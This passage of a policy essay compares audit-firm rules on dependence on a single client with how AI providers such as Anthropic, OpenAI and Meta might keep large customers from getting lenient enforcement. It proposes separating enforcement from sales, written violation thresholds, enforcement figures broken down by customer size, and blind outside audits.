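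The international ethics code for accountants now has a rule about dependence on one client. If a listed company or other client of public interest supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign.

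That rule wouldn't have covered Enron, whose $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was far more important to the Houston office that ran the audit, and to the partners whose careers depended on it.

Research is mixed on whether large clients get easier audits. In *Does Size Matter?* (2000), Reynolds and Francis compared clients by their importance to the local office of a big audit firm. They found no sign that auditors were more lenient with larger clients, and some evidence that they were stricter, probably to protect the firm's reputation. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying more for non-audit services showed more signs of manipulated earnings, but Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured fees and earnings.

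These findings may be too reassuring for AI providers. An audit firm signs a public opinion, and investors can sue it if the accounts turn out to be false. When an AI provider decides not to restrict a customer, outsiders usually don't learn there was a decision to make, so the provider's reputation is less at risk.

No customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic would fall below a 15% limit. But a customer that supplies 2% of a provider's revenue could account for half of one sales team's sales. The provider should therefore also measure how much each team depends on individual customers, and keep anyone whose bonus depends on a customer out of decisions about restricting that customer.

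### Safeguards against favouring large customers

The table compares what Meta has done about four safeguards with what the largest AI companies disclose.

| Safeguard | Meta | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement separate from sales | Operations staff assess three of six categories of listed accounts; Legal and Partnerships assess the others | No published account of what sales staff may do in an enforcement case |
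| Same written thresholds for everyone | Same content rules, but reportedly higher strike limits for big advertisers | Usage rules cover all customers; most thresholds for suspension are private |
| Enforcement figures by customer size | None published | Some totals, such as Anthropic's estimate of revenue from rule-breaking customers, but none by size |
| Outside audit | The Board reviewed cross-check, but Meta withheld the names on the lists | No published audit of how they treat large customers |

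The most urgent change is to separate enforcement from sales, because it requires few resources and removes the most direct pressure on enforcement staff. Sales staff should still be able to explain what a customer does, since they may know that a suspicious workflow is a legitimate security test, but they shouldn't have a vote on enforcement decisions. Meta pointed out, however, that all its teams eventually report to the same leaders. If an executive overrules the enforcement staff, the provider should record the reason and send it to a board member who isn't part of management.

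Written thresholds should combine a violation rate with a limit on serious violations. For example, the provider could investigate any customer whose confirmed violations exceed 0.1% of its tasks, and also any customer with a single confirmed cyberattack. The first rule adjusts for the customer's size, and the second prevents a large customer from hiding an attack among millions of harmless tasks. Meta worried that detailed public criteria would help people manipulate its lists. A provider could avoid this by publishing the principle and sharing the exact numbers only with an auditor.

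Separate enforcement figures for small and large customers would show differences that can't be seen in the totals. Suppose the invented provider confirms 200 violations by small customers in a year and restricts the account in 180 cases, or 90%. For large customers, it confirms 20 violations and restricts the account in eight cases, or 40%. The gap wouldn't prove favouritism, because the large customers may have fixed their problems faster, but it would give an auditor a reason to read the 12 cases that didn't lead to a restriction. With only ten large customers, readers might guess which one each case involved, so the provider could combine several years of figures before publishing them.

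An auditor could test for favouritism more directly by taking 100 old cases, removing the customers' names and revenue, and asking reviewers who hadn't seen the cases to decide them. If the new reviewers restricted large customers much more often than the provider had, revenue would be a likely explanation. Someone other than the provider's sales or enforcement managers should choose the auditor, and the provider's fees should be a small part of the auditor's income.
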